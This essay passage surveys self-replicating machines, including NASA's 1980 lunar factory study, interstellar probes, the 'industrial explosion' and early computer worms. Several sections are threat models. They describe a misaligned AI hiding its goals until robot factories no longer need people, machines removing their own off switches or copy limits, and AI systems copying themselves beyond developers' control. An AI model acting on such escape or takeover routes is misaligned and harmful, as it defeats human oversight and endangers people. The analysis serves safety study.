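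The study's most striking claims depend on the faster growth rule. Under that rule, output could reach a million tonnes a year after ten working years (20 calendar years) and 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 (36 calendar years), roughly what all human industry produced at the time. With ordinary doubling, output after 18 working years would be 13 million tonnes a year, nearly 300 times less. The faster rule is also idealized, because it assumes that thousands of machines can share one job without getting in each other's way and that every new part becomes useful at once.

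### How much it could make for itself

To estimate closure, the team first asked how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to get each chemical element it needed. For an element n, the kilograms of soil per kilogram of finished machinery are:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Oₙ is the element's share of the machinery, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemical plants recover, which the team assumed to be 0.93. (This R is unrelated to the reproduction number.) Copper makes up about 14 parts per million of the soil, so a machine that was 1 percent copper would need about 750 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. The design uses aluminium wire. Aluminium makes up 6.8 percent of the soil, so a machine that was 1 percent aluminium would need only 160 grams of soil per kilogram.

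The lunar factory needs 18 elements, and the team calculated that it could get all of them by processing 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. A factory that needed the 84 elements American industry used would have to process almost 3,000 kilograms. In both cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply 90 percent of the material. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the calculations at a conference, concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 percent from Earth might be cheaper.

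These figures make the factory look more independent than it would be, because they count only elements. Silicon, the main element in a microchip, is abundant on the Moon, but a factory could still be unable to make the chip. For finished parts, the study cites earlier work on non-replicating space factories that put achievable closure at 90 to 96 percent. The missing parts included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

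Each missing part requires another machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own. Suppose every part in the design requires, on average, m further parts to produce it. A design that starts with P parts then ends up with:

P(1 + m + m² + …) = P / (1 − m)

If m is 0.5, the design doubles in size. If m is 0.9, it grows tenfold, and if m is 1 or more, it never closes. Industry as a whole does close, but the study reported that nobody knew how small a factory could be and still close.

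### What 90 and 99 percent closure mean

At 90 percent closure by mass, every 100 tonnes of new machinery needs 10 tonnes from outside. At 99 percent it needs one tonne. Either way, the demand for imports doubles whenever the factory does:

| Doubling | Factory's mass afterwards (tonnes) | Imports for that doubling at 90% (tonnes) | At 99% (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| 5th | 3,200 | 160 | 16 |
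| 10th | 102,400 | 5,120 | 512 |
| 15th | 3.3 million | 164,000 | 16,400 |

If Earth can send no more than 100 tonnes per working year, the mass of one seed, a factory at 90 percent closure can add at most 1,000 tonnes a year. Above 1,000 tonnes, it can no longer double every year and instead grows by a fixed amount. At 99 percent closure, that threshold is 10,000 tonnes. Raising closure from 90 to 99 percent is a very large engineering achievement, but it delays the limit by only a little over three doublings. Growth stays exponential only if the suppliers also grow exponentially or closure reaches 100 percent.

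Mass is also a poor measure of how hard the last parts are to make. Chips weigh very little, so a factory could make 99.9 percent of its own parts by mass and still depend on the world's most complicated supply chain for the chips.

Some engineers have tried to avoid using chips. Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, describe a lunar replicator that would print its own electronics in the form of vacuum tubes, the bulky glass devices that early computers used. A tube requires only a few materials, all of which the Moon can supply. But a simple embedded processor has about 2,200 logic gates and a modern computer about 500 million, so a conventional computer built from tubes would be enormous. They proposed small, fixed neural circuits instead, and they had demonstrated one with two artificial neurons that steered a desktop robot around obstacles. By then, their printed electric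 motors were nearly complete, but they had not yet printed a working tube.

Replication and autonomy are hard to combine, because machines made from a few simple parts are the easiest to copy, while the most capable AI systems run on the parts that are hardest to make. A factory controlled by a handful of printed neurons might reach high closure, but it could not run a large AI model.

### Whether people could always switch it off

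The 1980 team suggested two ways to stop a lunar factory from multiplying. Its instructions could include a counter that ends replication after a set number of generations. People on Earth could also send a signal over a special channel to cut the main power line of one factory or all of them. The factory would be easier to turn off than a living body, which generates energy in every cell, because its electricity would come from a central source.

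The team was less confident about machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, which people might be physically unable to control once there were many of them. It suggested using predator machines to take the others apart. It argued that predators whose numbers grew only linearly could hold back an exponentially growing population, because destroying a machine is much quicker than copying one. The predators would have to start early, before their targets multiplied too fast for them to keep up.

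A more basic problem is that the factory might remove its own off switch. To repair itself, a factory must be able to analyse and rewire its components, and it could use the same skills to rewire a safety device. Leaving the device out of the factory's description of itself would probably not hide it, because team member Richard Laing had shown that a machine could in theory reproduce by inspecting its own structure.

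The team called this the "unpluggability problem" and asked what the simplest machine was that could find and disable a switch inside itself. It concluded that such a machine would probably need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs, and rebuilding its own hardware. The team left open whether these would be enough. AI agents now routinely write and run programs, so if they controlled a factory, the safety of the switch would depend more on what they could inspect and rebuild.

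The team also doubted that people would always be willing to use the switch. It asked whether society could "unplug" all its computers, or its social security system, without great harm. A country that depended on its robot factories for food and power would lose both if it turned them off.

One of the four participants, the NASA engineer Georg von Tiesenhausen, later wrote a memorandum on how such factories would manage themselves. *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982) describes three layers of control. The innermost layer compares the factory's condition with a stored model and corrects any differences. The second responds to outside events with stored programs and limited learning. An optional third layer, for surroundings too unpredictable for the other two, could reason, solve problems and make decisions.

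He restricted this intelligent layer in ways that still look sensible. It would exist only at the level of a whole field of factories, could not reach the innermost layer, and could only coordinate or strengthen the second. Each factory would pass only basic programs to its copies and keep the supervisory ones. Growth would end when the field reached its planned capacity, and the factories could then dismantle their reproductive machinery and use the parts for production. But he wanted them to be able to convert part of a plant back for replication if more growth became necessary.

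The memorandum makes staying fully functional the factory's most basic duty, which would normally override any other. It also has the controls ignore outside signals below a set threshold. Both rules are reasonable ways to keep a remote factory working through dust storms and false alarms, but an order to shut down is also an outside signal, and obeying it would conflict with the duty to stay functional. Von Tiesenhausen gave such an order no special status. His closing list of unsolved problems included how much people should intervene, and at what points.

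Ellery and Eiben would control their replicator by withholding materials it needs, rather than by relying on it to obey. It needs sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, so people on Earth could stop the whole population from replicating by withholding salt. Without salt, the machines could not make some magnets, clear glass, silicone or several other products. A second control would withhold metals that come from a few ore sites on the Moon. Neither argument nor reprogramming would let the machines do without a missing element, though they might look for another source. Ellery and Eiben point out that withholding salt would not work on Mars. It would not work on Earth either, because salt is abundant in the sea.

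Their plan also includes building replicators only at a central site, which would give up the exponential growth that makes replication attractive. Commercial pressure would work against such a restriction. Ellery's later paper *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* says that people are unlikely to renounce the technology because it is too useful. The 1980 team expected the same pressure. They predicted that if a company sold "mule" factories that could not reproduce, a black market would develop in kits that restored that ability.

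### Machines that have copied themselves

NASA's team planned to build a self-replicating factory in three stages. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from large ready-made units, such as circuit cards and sections of arm. Next, it would use smaller pieces, such as chips, motors and gears. In the third stage, it would also build the machines that make those pieces. For the first demonstration, Freitas and Merkle describe a depot that holds enough units for two robot arms and their computers, all in known positions. In *Self-replicating systems* (1980), von Tiesenhausen and his colleague Wesley Darbro laid out a 20-year development programme. After Frosch left in 1981, NASA's new leaders did not fund the idea.

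Laboratories have since reached the first stage in simple forms. Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues (2005), in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, built robots from 10-centimetre cubes, each cut diagonally into two halves that could swivel against each other. Electromagnets held the cubes together. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up more cubes from two feeding points, and stacked them into a second working tower in about two and a half minutes. People supplied the feeding points with cubes that already contained motors and processors, so the robot copied its own arrangement but made none of its parts.

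*Kinematic Self-Replication in Reconfigurable Organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) describes clusters of living cells that made copies of themselves. The researchers formed frog cells into swimming clusters and put them in a dish with thousands of loose stem cells. The moving clusters pushed loose cells into piles, and the larger piles developed into new swimming clusters within about five days. The process usually died out after a generation or two. A computer search found that C-shaped clusters gathered cells better, and these lasted up to four generations. The researchers had to supply fresh loose cells each time. In one way the clusters depended on outside help even more than the cubes did, because their reproduction number soon fell below 1 even when they had material.

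The most widespread machine that can partly copy itself is a 3D printer. RepRap, a project that began at the University of Bath in 2005, designed printers that could print roughly half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assembled the machine by hand. These printers spread around the world only because people chose to build them.

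Factories where robots make robots are older than any of these experiments. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots with only 100 supervisory staff. The company expected output worth about $70 million in the first year and hoped to reach $300 million within five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce. These were the company's forecasts, and the staff numbers left out the people who made the plant's materials or supplied its power.

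Makers of humanoid robots now have similar plans. In early 2025, Apptronik announced that its Apollo robots would work in the factories of its manufacturing partner, Jabil, and might eventually build more Apollos. Figure announced a production line for up to 12,000 robots a year and said that its humanoids would help to assemble them. Even if robots did all the final assembly, people would still be needed to make the chips, batteries, magnets, bearings and gears, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a robot workforce that can make all of those. As of 2026, the closest thing to a fully self-replicating factory is still the whole industrial economy, which includes billions of people.

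### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, ask what would happen if AI and robots replaced those people. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar are researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, and they describe the piece as a rough research note. They expect AI to automate thinking first. Physical industry would then start to feed its own growth, though more slowly than software, in three stages:

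- In the first stage, AI systems plan and direct human labour. The authors think that better direction alone could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
- In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. With existing physical technology, the authors estimate that this industry could copy itself about once a year.
- The third stage is molecular manufacturing, which they consider much more speculative. Here they think the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days.

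For the second stage, the authors assume that AI can already do nearly all mental work cheaply, that robots can do nearly all manual work, and that their owners reinvest most of the output in growth. They expect doubling times to shorten from then on because manufacturers get better with practice.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (Moorhouse, 2026), Damon Binder, a physicist who works on biosecurity, uses a different method and also gets a doubling time of about a year. He estimates how fast an economy could copy itself if labour were free, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry.

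Suppose a simplified economy has machines and buildings worth three times its annual output, and 5 percent of them wear out each year. If it reinvests all its output, this stock grows by 1/3 − 0.05, or about 28 percent a year, and doubles in a little under three years. To double in one year, the stock would have to be worth slightly less than one year's output. The economy would have to run equipment around the clock and avoid expensive structures built to last for decades. This may be why Binder expects a fast-growing economy to prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure.

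Cutting the doubling time from a year to a week depends on how quickly practice shortens each doubling. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, an invented figure. The tenth doubling would take seven weeks and the eighteenth about eight days, and all 18 would fit into less than five years. At 5 percent, the eighteenth would still take about five months. The estimate of days therefore depends heavily on this rate, which nobody has measured for an industry without human workers.

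One reader who shared Moorhouse's interview on a forum thought Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said "very little about its likelihood". The NASA study's growth table has the same limitation. Binder and the NASA study both calculate how fast a system would grow once it could copy itself, and both assume that somebody has solved the problem of closure.

### Why people would want it

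*The industrial explosion* predicts that the incentives will be huge. Its forum version says that cheap physical labour could help end hunger and disease and let everyone live as comfortably as only the very richest do now. In 1979, Frosch told an audience in San Francisco that 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon could grow in 20 years into an industry able to make 9 million tonnes of aluminium a year. The 1980 team hoped that moving heavy industry to the Moon would let much of the Earth return to something like wilderness.

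The investment could also pay very well. The team considered a factory that grew a thousandfold over 20 years before it sold anything. Even if each seed-sized part of the factory produced goods worth only 1 percent of the original investment each year, and inflation was 10 percent, the full-grown factory would repay its investors in about eight months. The team warned that this assumes steady prices, and that prices would fall if a thousand factories flooded the market.

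Countries would have military reasons as well, since factories that make robots can also make weapons. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world and become dominant, and whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage even if they had lost the race to build the most capable AI. Binder thinks competition would make it hard for any country to choose slower growth.

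### What such an industry would give a misaligned AI

Factories and robots that build more of themselves would help a misaligned AI mainly by removing its need for human labour. If it controlled a closed robot industry, it could keep running without any human cooperation.

Companies and governments would build self-replicating factories openly because they wanted what the factories produced, so an AI might not have to build them in secret, as it would a molecular replicator. The danger would come if the AI systems that ran the factories had goals their owners did not know about, and waited to act on them until the factories no longer needed people. This makes the scenario easier to believe than one in which an AI invents a new technology in a week, but it also gives people many years to check the systems and change the design.

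The AI would be much more independent in the second stage than in the first. While it directs human workers, they can refuse to work once they realise something is wrong. It could deceive or pay them, but it would still need them. Once robots do the physical work, a strike would no longer stop it.

Even then, the AI would not be independent until the robots could make chips. The most advanced chips come from a few plants, mostly in Taiwan, which use lithography machines that only one Dutch company makes. That company depends on thousands of suppliers. If the robot industry were cut off from any important part of this supply chain, it could not expand its computing power, but the AI could keep running for a while on the chips it had. If a tenth of them failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years.

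### Energy, land and sites that people can seize

According to the interview summary in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Binder argues that scarce raw materials would not be a hard barrier to growth. Energy looks like a firmer limit, at least on Earth. People use about 20 trillion watts. If a square metre of solar panel averages 40 watts over days, nights and bad weather, meeting that demand would take about 500,000 square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Spain. After energy use had doubled eight times, the panels would cover 128 million square kilometres, most of the world's land. Nuclear reactors would take up less room, but after nine doublings their waste heat would warm the Earth by about four degrees in the simplified model that Freitas used for grey goo.

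These figures assume that energy use grows in step with industry, and better technology could allow more growth than they suggest. They allow for an economy hundreds of times larger than today's, but they limit how long very fast growth could last. A robot industry that began at a thousandth the size of today's economy could double about 18 times before it ran out of land for solar panels. In the invented example where each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the last, the doubling time would fall to about a week just as the land ran out.

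Growth in space would remove this limit, but a factory on the Moon would first have to solve the closure problem without help from Earth's industry.

Factories are also much easier to find than most replicators. A chip plant or a large solar farm stays in one place and covers enough land for satellites to see it. It needs roads, water and power lines, which people can cut. If the industry doubled every year, a government that noticed a problem would have months to act before the next doubling, compared with the three and a half hours that Freitas's airborne replicators might leave.

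People may know about a factory and still not shut it down. Its owners would lose money, the public might lose essential goods, and a government that closed its own plants could fall behind a rival that kept building. The robots might also be able to defend the sites, and the number of robots would grow every year. Seizing the factories would be easiest while people still did much of the physical work, but at that stage the AI might not yet have given anyone a reason to try.

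## Self-reproducing space probes and whether copies stay faithful

Unlike a factory on Earth, a self-reproducing probe at another star would be out of its makers' reach. A radioed order would take years to arrive, and by then the probe's copies might have left. The makers would depend on the limits they built into the first probe and on every later copy inheriting them. The debate about such probes began in 1980 as an argument about whether intelligent life exists elsewhere in the Galaxy.

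### Tipler's argument

The physicist Frank Tipler published the argument in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* in 1980. A shorter version, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (Tipler, 1981), appeared in *Physics Today*, and a Catalan magazine printed the full paper as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981).

He reasoned that any species able to send radio signals between stars would have rockets at least as good as those of 1980 and would soon be able to build a replicator with roughly human intelligence. The species could send one to a nearby star, where the probe would mine asteroids and comets, build several copies of itself and their rockets, and send them on to the next stars. Once it had made enough copies, it would stop copying itself and explore that system.

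Suppose stars are 5 light-years apart on average, and a probe flies at a twentieth of the speed of light and needs 100 years to copy itself. Each step then takes 200 years, and the probes cross the Galaxy, about 100,000 light-years wide, in 4 million years. With the rockets of 1980 they would need about 300 million years, still short compared with the 11 to 18 billion years that Tipler gave as the Galaxy's age. He estimated that the launch would cost about $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme, because the probes would build everything after that themselves. The probes would also carry on if their makers died out. Since no probes are here, Tipler concluded that nobody else in the Galaxy has the technology to send them.

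The argument is strong because it requires only one civilisation to launch one successful probe. Its weak point is the claim that no probes are here. Tipler conceded that advanced visitors could hide. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, notes that NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no sign of a probe at Vesta or Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, but spacecraft have not visited large parts of the solar system.

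### Sagan and Newman's reply

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 with the paper "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, they argued that such probes would behave like a virus, spreading unchecked, using up a huge fraction of the Galaxy's raw materials, and endangering their makers along with every species they met. A civilisation able to build them would realise this and decide not to, so the absence of probes would not show that humanity is alone.

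Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler did. If a 1,000-tonne probe and its descendants never stopped copying, they would need only about 116 doublings to match the mass of all the stars in the Galaxy, which would take less than 12,000 years at 100 years per doubling. But the probes could not reach most of that material so soon. Freitas and Merkle point out that an expanding sphere of probes can grow no faster than the probes can fly, so exponential growth eventually gives way to growth proportional to the cube of time. Faster copying would therefore not fill the Galaxy much sooner. Whether a probe stops after a few copies, as Tipler's would, or continues until it runs out of material matters more than how fast it copies.

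Sagan and Newman argue more convincingly that the probes would be dangerous than that nobody would build them. Their explanation requires every civilisation to be prudent, but one reader of the site Centauri Dreams objected that people built nuclear weapons despite the danger to themselves. In a 1983 paper quoted on the site, Freitas argued that an apparently untouched galaxy rules out only civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like, exploitative, highly-observable technology", so quieter ones might exist unnoticed.

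The dispute over whether extraterrestrial intelligence exists continues. *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, a conference abstract, calls the counter-arguments weak. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* (2022) reports Alex Ellery's view that economics makes self-replicating machines inevitable.

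### Whether a limit survives copying

Tipler considered the danger of losing control of the probes in his 1980 paper, three years before Sagan and Newman raised it. He recognised that an imperfect copy might lack the program that kept it under control. He suggested that the makers could build that program so deeply into the rest that a copy without it could not reproduce. They could also have the probes establish colonies of the makers' own species, which would destroy any probe that escaped control. Or they might not mind, since a runaway probe would be an intelligent being with its own claim to freedom. The second option needs a capable colony wherever a runaway might appear.

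A limit on copying depends on how reliably it passes from parent to copy, and even rare errors can defeat it. Suppose each copying event has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the limit. Among a billion probes copied from parents with a working limit, about a thousand will have none. These will keep multiplying after the others stop on schedule. They need about 20 doublings to reach a billion, so if each doubling takes 1,000 years of building and travel, they will outnumber the rest in about 20,000 years.

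For an even chance that none of the billion copies breaks the limit, the failure rate would have to be about 7 in 10 billion. With a hundred billion copies, roughly one per star, the rate would have to be about 7 in a trillion.

The dangerous errors remove the limit but leave the copying machinery intact, like changes to unit D in von Neumann's design. Tipler's proposal in effect moves the limit into the parts that do the copying. Ellery and Eiben go further and suggest designing replicators so that any mutation breaks them. They cite experiments with Avida, a system for evolving computer programs, which indicate that a program can replicate without being able to evolve.

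A generation limit is harder to protect from copying errors if it is stored as a number. In ordinary binary code, one wrong bit can turn "13 generations" into 8,205 while every other part of the probe still works.

### Error correction and what it assumes

Engineers already know how to copy information with very few mistakes. The simplest method is to store each bit three times and take a majority vote. If each stored bit has a probability e of being wrong, the vote fails only when at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of about:

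3e²

With three copies and a majority vote, an error rate of one in a million falls to 3 in a trillion, and with five copies it falls to about 1 in 10¹⁷. More efficient codes add a few check bits to a block of data. The (7,4) Hamming code, for example, adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct any single error among the seven.

Ellery and Eiben report that space systems routinely achieve one error per billion bits, and they want a self-replicating machine to achieve one per 10¹⁵. At that rate, a limit stored in 1,000 bits would be damaged in about one in a trillion copies. Among a hundred billion copies, the chance that any had a damaged limit would be about 10 percent. Adding protection reduces the error rate exponentially, while the resources needed grow only linearly.

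This is a strong reply to the one-in-a-million example, but it rests on several assumptions:

- Errors strike more or less independently. A burst of radiation or a faulty copying head could spoil several stored versions of the same bit, although some codes can repair bursts up to a set length.
- The checking machinery works in every generation. A probe with a broken checker would pass later errors on to its descendants.
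- The dangerous errors are in the stored description and not in the hardware that reads it.
- The original is correct. Error correction would preserve a design mistake or a misaligned goal as faithfully as everything else.
- Nothing changes the description on purpose.

Ellery and Eiben accept that such codes would have "slowed evolution rather than halted it". They also warn that partial control may be more dangerous than none, because it gives people an illusion of control.

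### Kowald on errors in the hardware

Axel Kowald, who studies ageing at Newcastle University, is concerned that small physical faults, which no code can repair, could build up in probes even if their software remained perfect. A probe's machine tools cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy, and they make the tools of the next generation. Biologists raised the same worry in the 1960s about ribosomes, which help to build new ribosomes. In their models, if accuracy is below a critical level, each generation is worse than the last until the system collapses, which they called an "error catastrophe". Above that level, the error rate stabilises, as it normally does in living cells.

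Kowald's toy model assumes the first outcome. A probe in generation n works at a fraction S of its original quality, and the time T that it needs to build a copy grows as quality falls:

S = qⁿ

T = k / (S − S₀)

Here q is the share of quality that each generation keeps, S₀ is the level at which copying stops, and k sets the overall speed. Kowald chose a 5 percent loss per generation, a cutoff at 10 percent of the original quality, and a first copying time of 500 years. With stars 5 light-years apart and probes flying at a hundredth of the speed of light, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years, the next 100 take 114,000, and the probes never get past 225 light-years.

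The constant loss makes this collapse inevitable, though Kowald admits that a civilisation could avoid it by building sufficiently accurate probes. He argues that none would bother, because less accurate probes are simpler and copy themselves faster, and mortal engineers would have little interest in results that arrive after 40,000 years. This explanation has the same weakness as Sagan and Newman's, since a single more patient civilisation would be an exception. It also assumes that the builders are biological and have limited lifespans, but they could be machines.

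The model also gives every probe the same rate of loss. A line that lost only 1 percent per generation would travel about 1,150 light-years before it stopped, long after lines with higher losses had died out. Variation in copying quality would favour the lines that copied well. Human industry is also a counterexample to steady decline, because machinists have repeatedly used crude tools to make more accurate ones. For instance, they can make very flat plates by grinding three rough ones against each other in turn.

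Hardware may still be the harder problem. A probe would need full closure, since it could not import what it lacked from Earth as a lunar factory could, and its parts would have to survive flights lasting centuries. Failing at either would stop the probe regardless of its makers' safeguards.

### Ellery's copy counter

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* proposes a limit on copying modeled on animal cells. Each time a human cell divides, the protective ends of its chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter, and after roughly 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. Ellery's replicator would store its instructions in tiny magnetic rings, with a tail of blank rings attached. Before each round of copying, the machine would remove one ring from its tail and give its offspring tails of the same reduced length, so copying would end once the blank rings ran out.

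If each machine makes two copies per round and survives, the population triples every round. One machine would become 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, after 13 rounds and about 280 billion after 24, enough to explore the Galaxy. The tail of rings is more robust than a stored number because a flipped bit cannot restore a missing ring.

But allowing two offspring per round requires a second counter to stop the machine after the second one. If that counter fails, the machine could keep producing offspring without using up its tail. Ellery compares this with cancer, because the cells in 85 to 90 percent of human tumours have switched on an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres, which lets them keep dividing. He therefore adds a stored computer virus that would wreck the circuits a machine needs to reproduce if it began a third offspring.

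Adding layers of safeguards helps less than it seems to, because copies inherit failures. A probe that loses one safeguard still behaves normally and passes the defect on, so a second can break generations later. If a hundred billion probes were each 24 copyings removed from the first, and each of their two safeguards had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking at every copying, the chance that a given probe had lost both would be about (24/1,000,000)², and about 58 probes would have neither. Multiplying one in a million by itself gives one in a trillion, which suggests that probably no probe would lose both, but that figure covers only the chance of both breaking at the same copying. To prevent defects from building up, each parent would have to test both safeguards in every copy and scrap any copy that failed.

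### Probes that prey on other probes

A copying error could also turn some probes into predators that use other probes as raw material. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) describes how this might happen after an error large enough that the mutants no longer recognise the original probes as their own kind. If the predators then consumed nearly all the other probes, that might explain why nobody has seen any.

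Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this idea on a network of stars. He applied the Lotka-Volterra equations, a simple model that ecologists use for predators and their prey. With x prey and y predators, they are:

dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = abxy − my

Prey multiply at rate r, predators catch them at a rate set by a, each catch yields b new predators, and predators die at rate m. The populations balance at x = m/(ab) prey and y = r/a predators. In this basic model, if prey breed faster, the balance point has more predators but the same number of prey. The number of prey there is never zero, because predators starve when they run short of prey.

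Forgan found many stable outcomes in which relatively large numbers of prey probes survived across the Galaxy, sometimes outnumbering the predators. The 2022 paper criticises some of his assumptions but also concludes that predators cannot explain the absence of probes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) also argues that a predator cannot catch the leading probes. It arises inside a region that the original probes are already leaving in all directions, flies no faster than they do, and has to stop to copy itself.

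Predators would make a poor defence for the same reasons. Predators released late would probably never catch every runaway. They would also be a second population of replicators whose limits might fail.

### When the machine can redesign itself

Kowald's probes "will never change their minds or question their mission". Tipler's probes could do both, because he gave them roughly human intelligence. He also suggested that they could develop new technology after they arrived. Such a machine could deliberately change its own description.

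Error-correcting codes don't protect against a machine that rewrites its instructions, because it can also calculate new check bits to match. Its makers could require a digital signature that only they could produce, but a machine able to rebuild its own hardware could make offspring that skipped the check.

In the worked example, random errors disabled the limit in a thousand probes out of a billion. Deliberate changes would also follow a different pattern, because a billion identical machines in similar situations would tend to reason alike. If the limit interfered with their goal and one found a way to remove it, most of the others might too. The number of probes without a working limit could then be close to zero or close to a billion, and a long record without failures would be little help in predicting which.

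Intelligence could also make copies more faithful. A machine that aimed to pass on its goals could test each copy for faults, including ones its designers had never thought of, and scrap any that failed. This would help if the goals were good, but a misaligned machine would preserve the wrong goals just as carefully.

Ellery and Eiben would avoid the problem by fixing the settings of the machine's neural circuits so that it could not learn, and by letting replicators receive messages but not send them. They acknowledge that fixing the settings is difficult because circuits made by a printer vary slightly and need some adjustment to work properly. A machine that could not learn would also lose much of its ability to cope with surroundings its makers had not foreseen, which probes would need more than most machines.

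### Whether selection favours AI systems that spread

Through selection, a trait can become common without anyone wanting it to. This requires only that copies differ, pass on their differences, and multiply at different rates. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies this to artificial intelligence. He argues that AI agents will compete and vary, and that those that look after their own interests with little regard for people may be better at persisting. He therefore expects the most successful agents to have undesirable traits.

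"Selfish" here describes an effect and requires no motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, calls traits selfish if they expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. By this definition, an AI system acts selfishly if it helps people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well, even if they asked for its help.

A small advantage in copying compounds with each round of copying. If one AI system in a thousand has a trait that lets it spread 10 percent faster per round, systems with the trait will make up half the population after about 73 rounds.

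Digital copies are normally exact. A developer can compare the weights of two copies of a model bit by bit, and if all the copies are identical, selection has no differences to act on. Developers also decide which models to train, release and withdraw, so they are more like dog breeders than bystanders watching wolves evolve. Ellery and Eiben describe a similar arrangement for robots, in which designs can recombine freely but a single centre builds the machines, and human operators can stop it from building any they do not want.

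This objection is convincing for copies of a single model, but less so for AI systems in general. Developers produce new versions all the time, customers retrain open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), and even identical copies can diverge if they keep different records or pass notes to one another. Selection can act on all of these differences.

Designers can outweigh a 10 percent advantage if they remove slightly more than 9 percent of the systems with the trait in each round and leave the others alone. They must be able to recognise the trait and be willing to act on it. A company may keep a trait that also makes its product more popular, and its own choices will favour a trait that makes systems look harmless in tests. Developers would also lose the control that breeders have over which animals reproduce if an AI system could copy itself onto computers they do not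 run.

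## Computer worms that escaped their makers

Computer worms, which have no intelligence, have been copying themselves onto other people's computers since the 1980s. They are the only man-made replicators that have repeatedly escaped their makers, so researchers have been able to measure how fast they spread and how long people took to stop them.

### The Xerox experiments

The first programs called worms had a useful purpose. In *The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe building them at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers shared a network and many sat idle at night. A worm consisted of several "segments", each running on a different machine and carrying a number that specified how many machines the worm should occupy. If one segment stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and copied the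 program to it. A worm could occupy a machine only if the machine replied that it was free and accepted a request to restart. The worms delivered a cartoon of the day to people's screens, placed wake-up calls by telephone, and tested the network.

The researchers left a small worm running one night and found dozens of crashed machines the next morning. When someone restarted one, the worm loaded itself again and the machine crashed again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. The worm's remaining segments therefore never reached their target number and kept loading onto more machines, which also crashed. Some of the computers were in locked rooms. The researchers had built in an emergency message that told every segment to stop. It stopped the worm, but about 100 crashed computers remained around the building.

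If they were right about the cause, the faulty copies could not reproduce, which is what Ellery and Eiben want of faulty space replicators. But at Xerox, healthy segments kept producing broken copies, each of which disabled a computer.

Shoch and Hupp also found that a network fault could make a worm grow. If someone disconnected the cable between a worm's two segments, each segment would treat the other as lost and start a replacement. Reconnecting the cable then left two worms instead of one. They made segments shut down if they repeatedly failed to receive reports from the others, and added a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a set limit. After the initial tests the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

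Xerox was well placed to stop its worm because it owned all the machines, and the copies still contained working code for obeying the stop message. Shoch and Hupp also recall an earlier experiment on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, in which a program called Reaper searched for copies of a program called Creeper and logged them out. Reaper was a software version of the predator machines that NASA's lunar factory team later suggested.

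### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that broke into computers on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 machines. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that the worm could infect only Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers running versions of Berkeley Unix, which Bill Joy had developed. The University of Pennsylvania later found records of 210 attempts to break in over 12 hours, all of which failed because none of the targeted machines were susceptible.

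In *Computer Security* (1989), the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that the worm had infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. If that took 12 hours, the number of infected computers doubled about once an hour.

Morris had tried to limit the copying but misjudged the rate. When a new copy found another running on the same machine, one of the two would normally shut down. Administrators could have exploited this by running a harmless imitation, which may be why Morris made one copy in seven skip the check. A machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours. If they had all succeeded, the one-in-seven rule alone would have left about 32 copies running. The other copies also spent time guessing passwords before shutting down. The load severely slowed or crashed computers, which also made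 the worm obvious.

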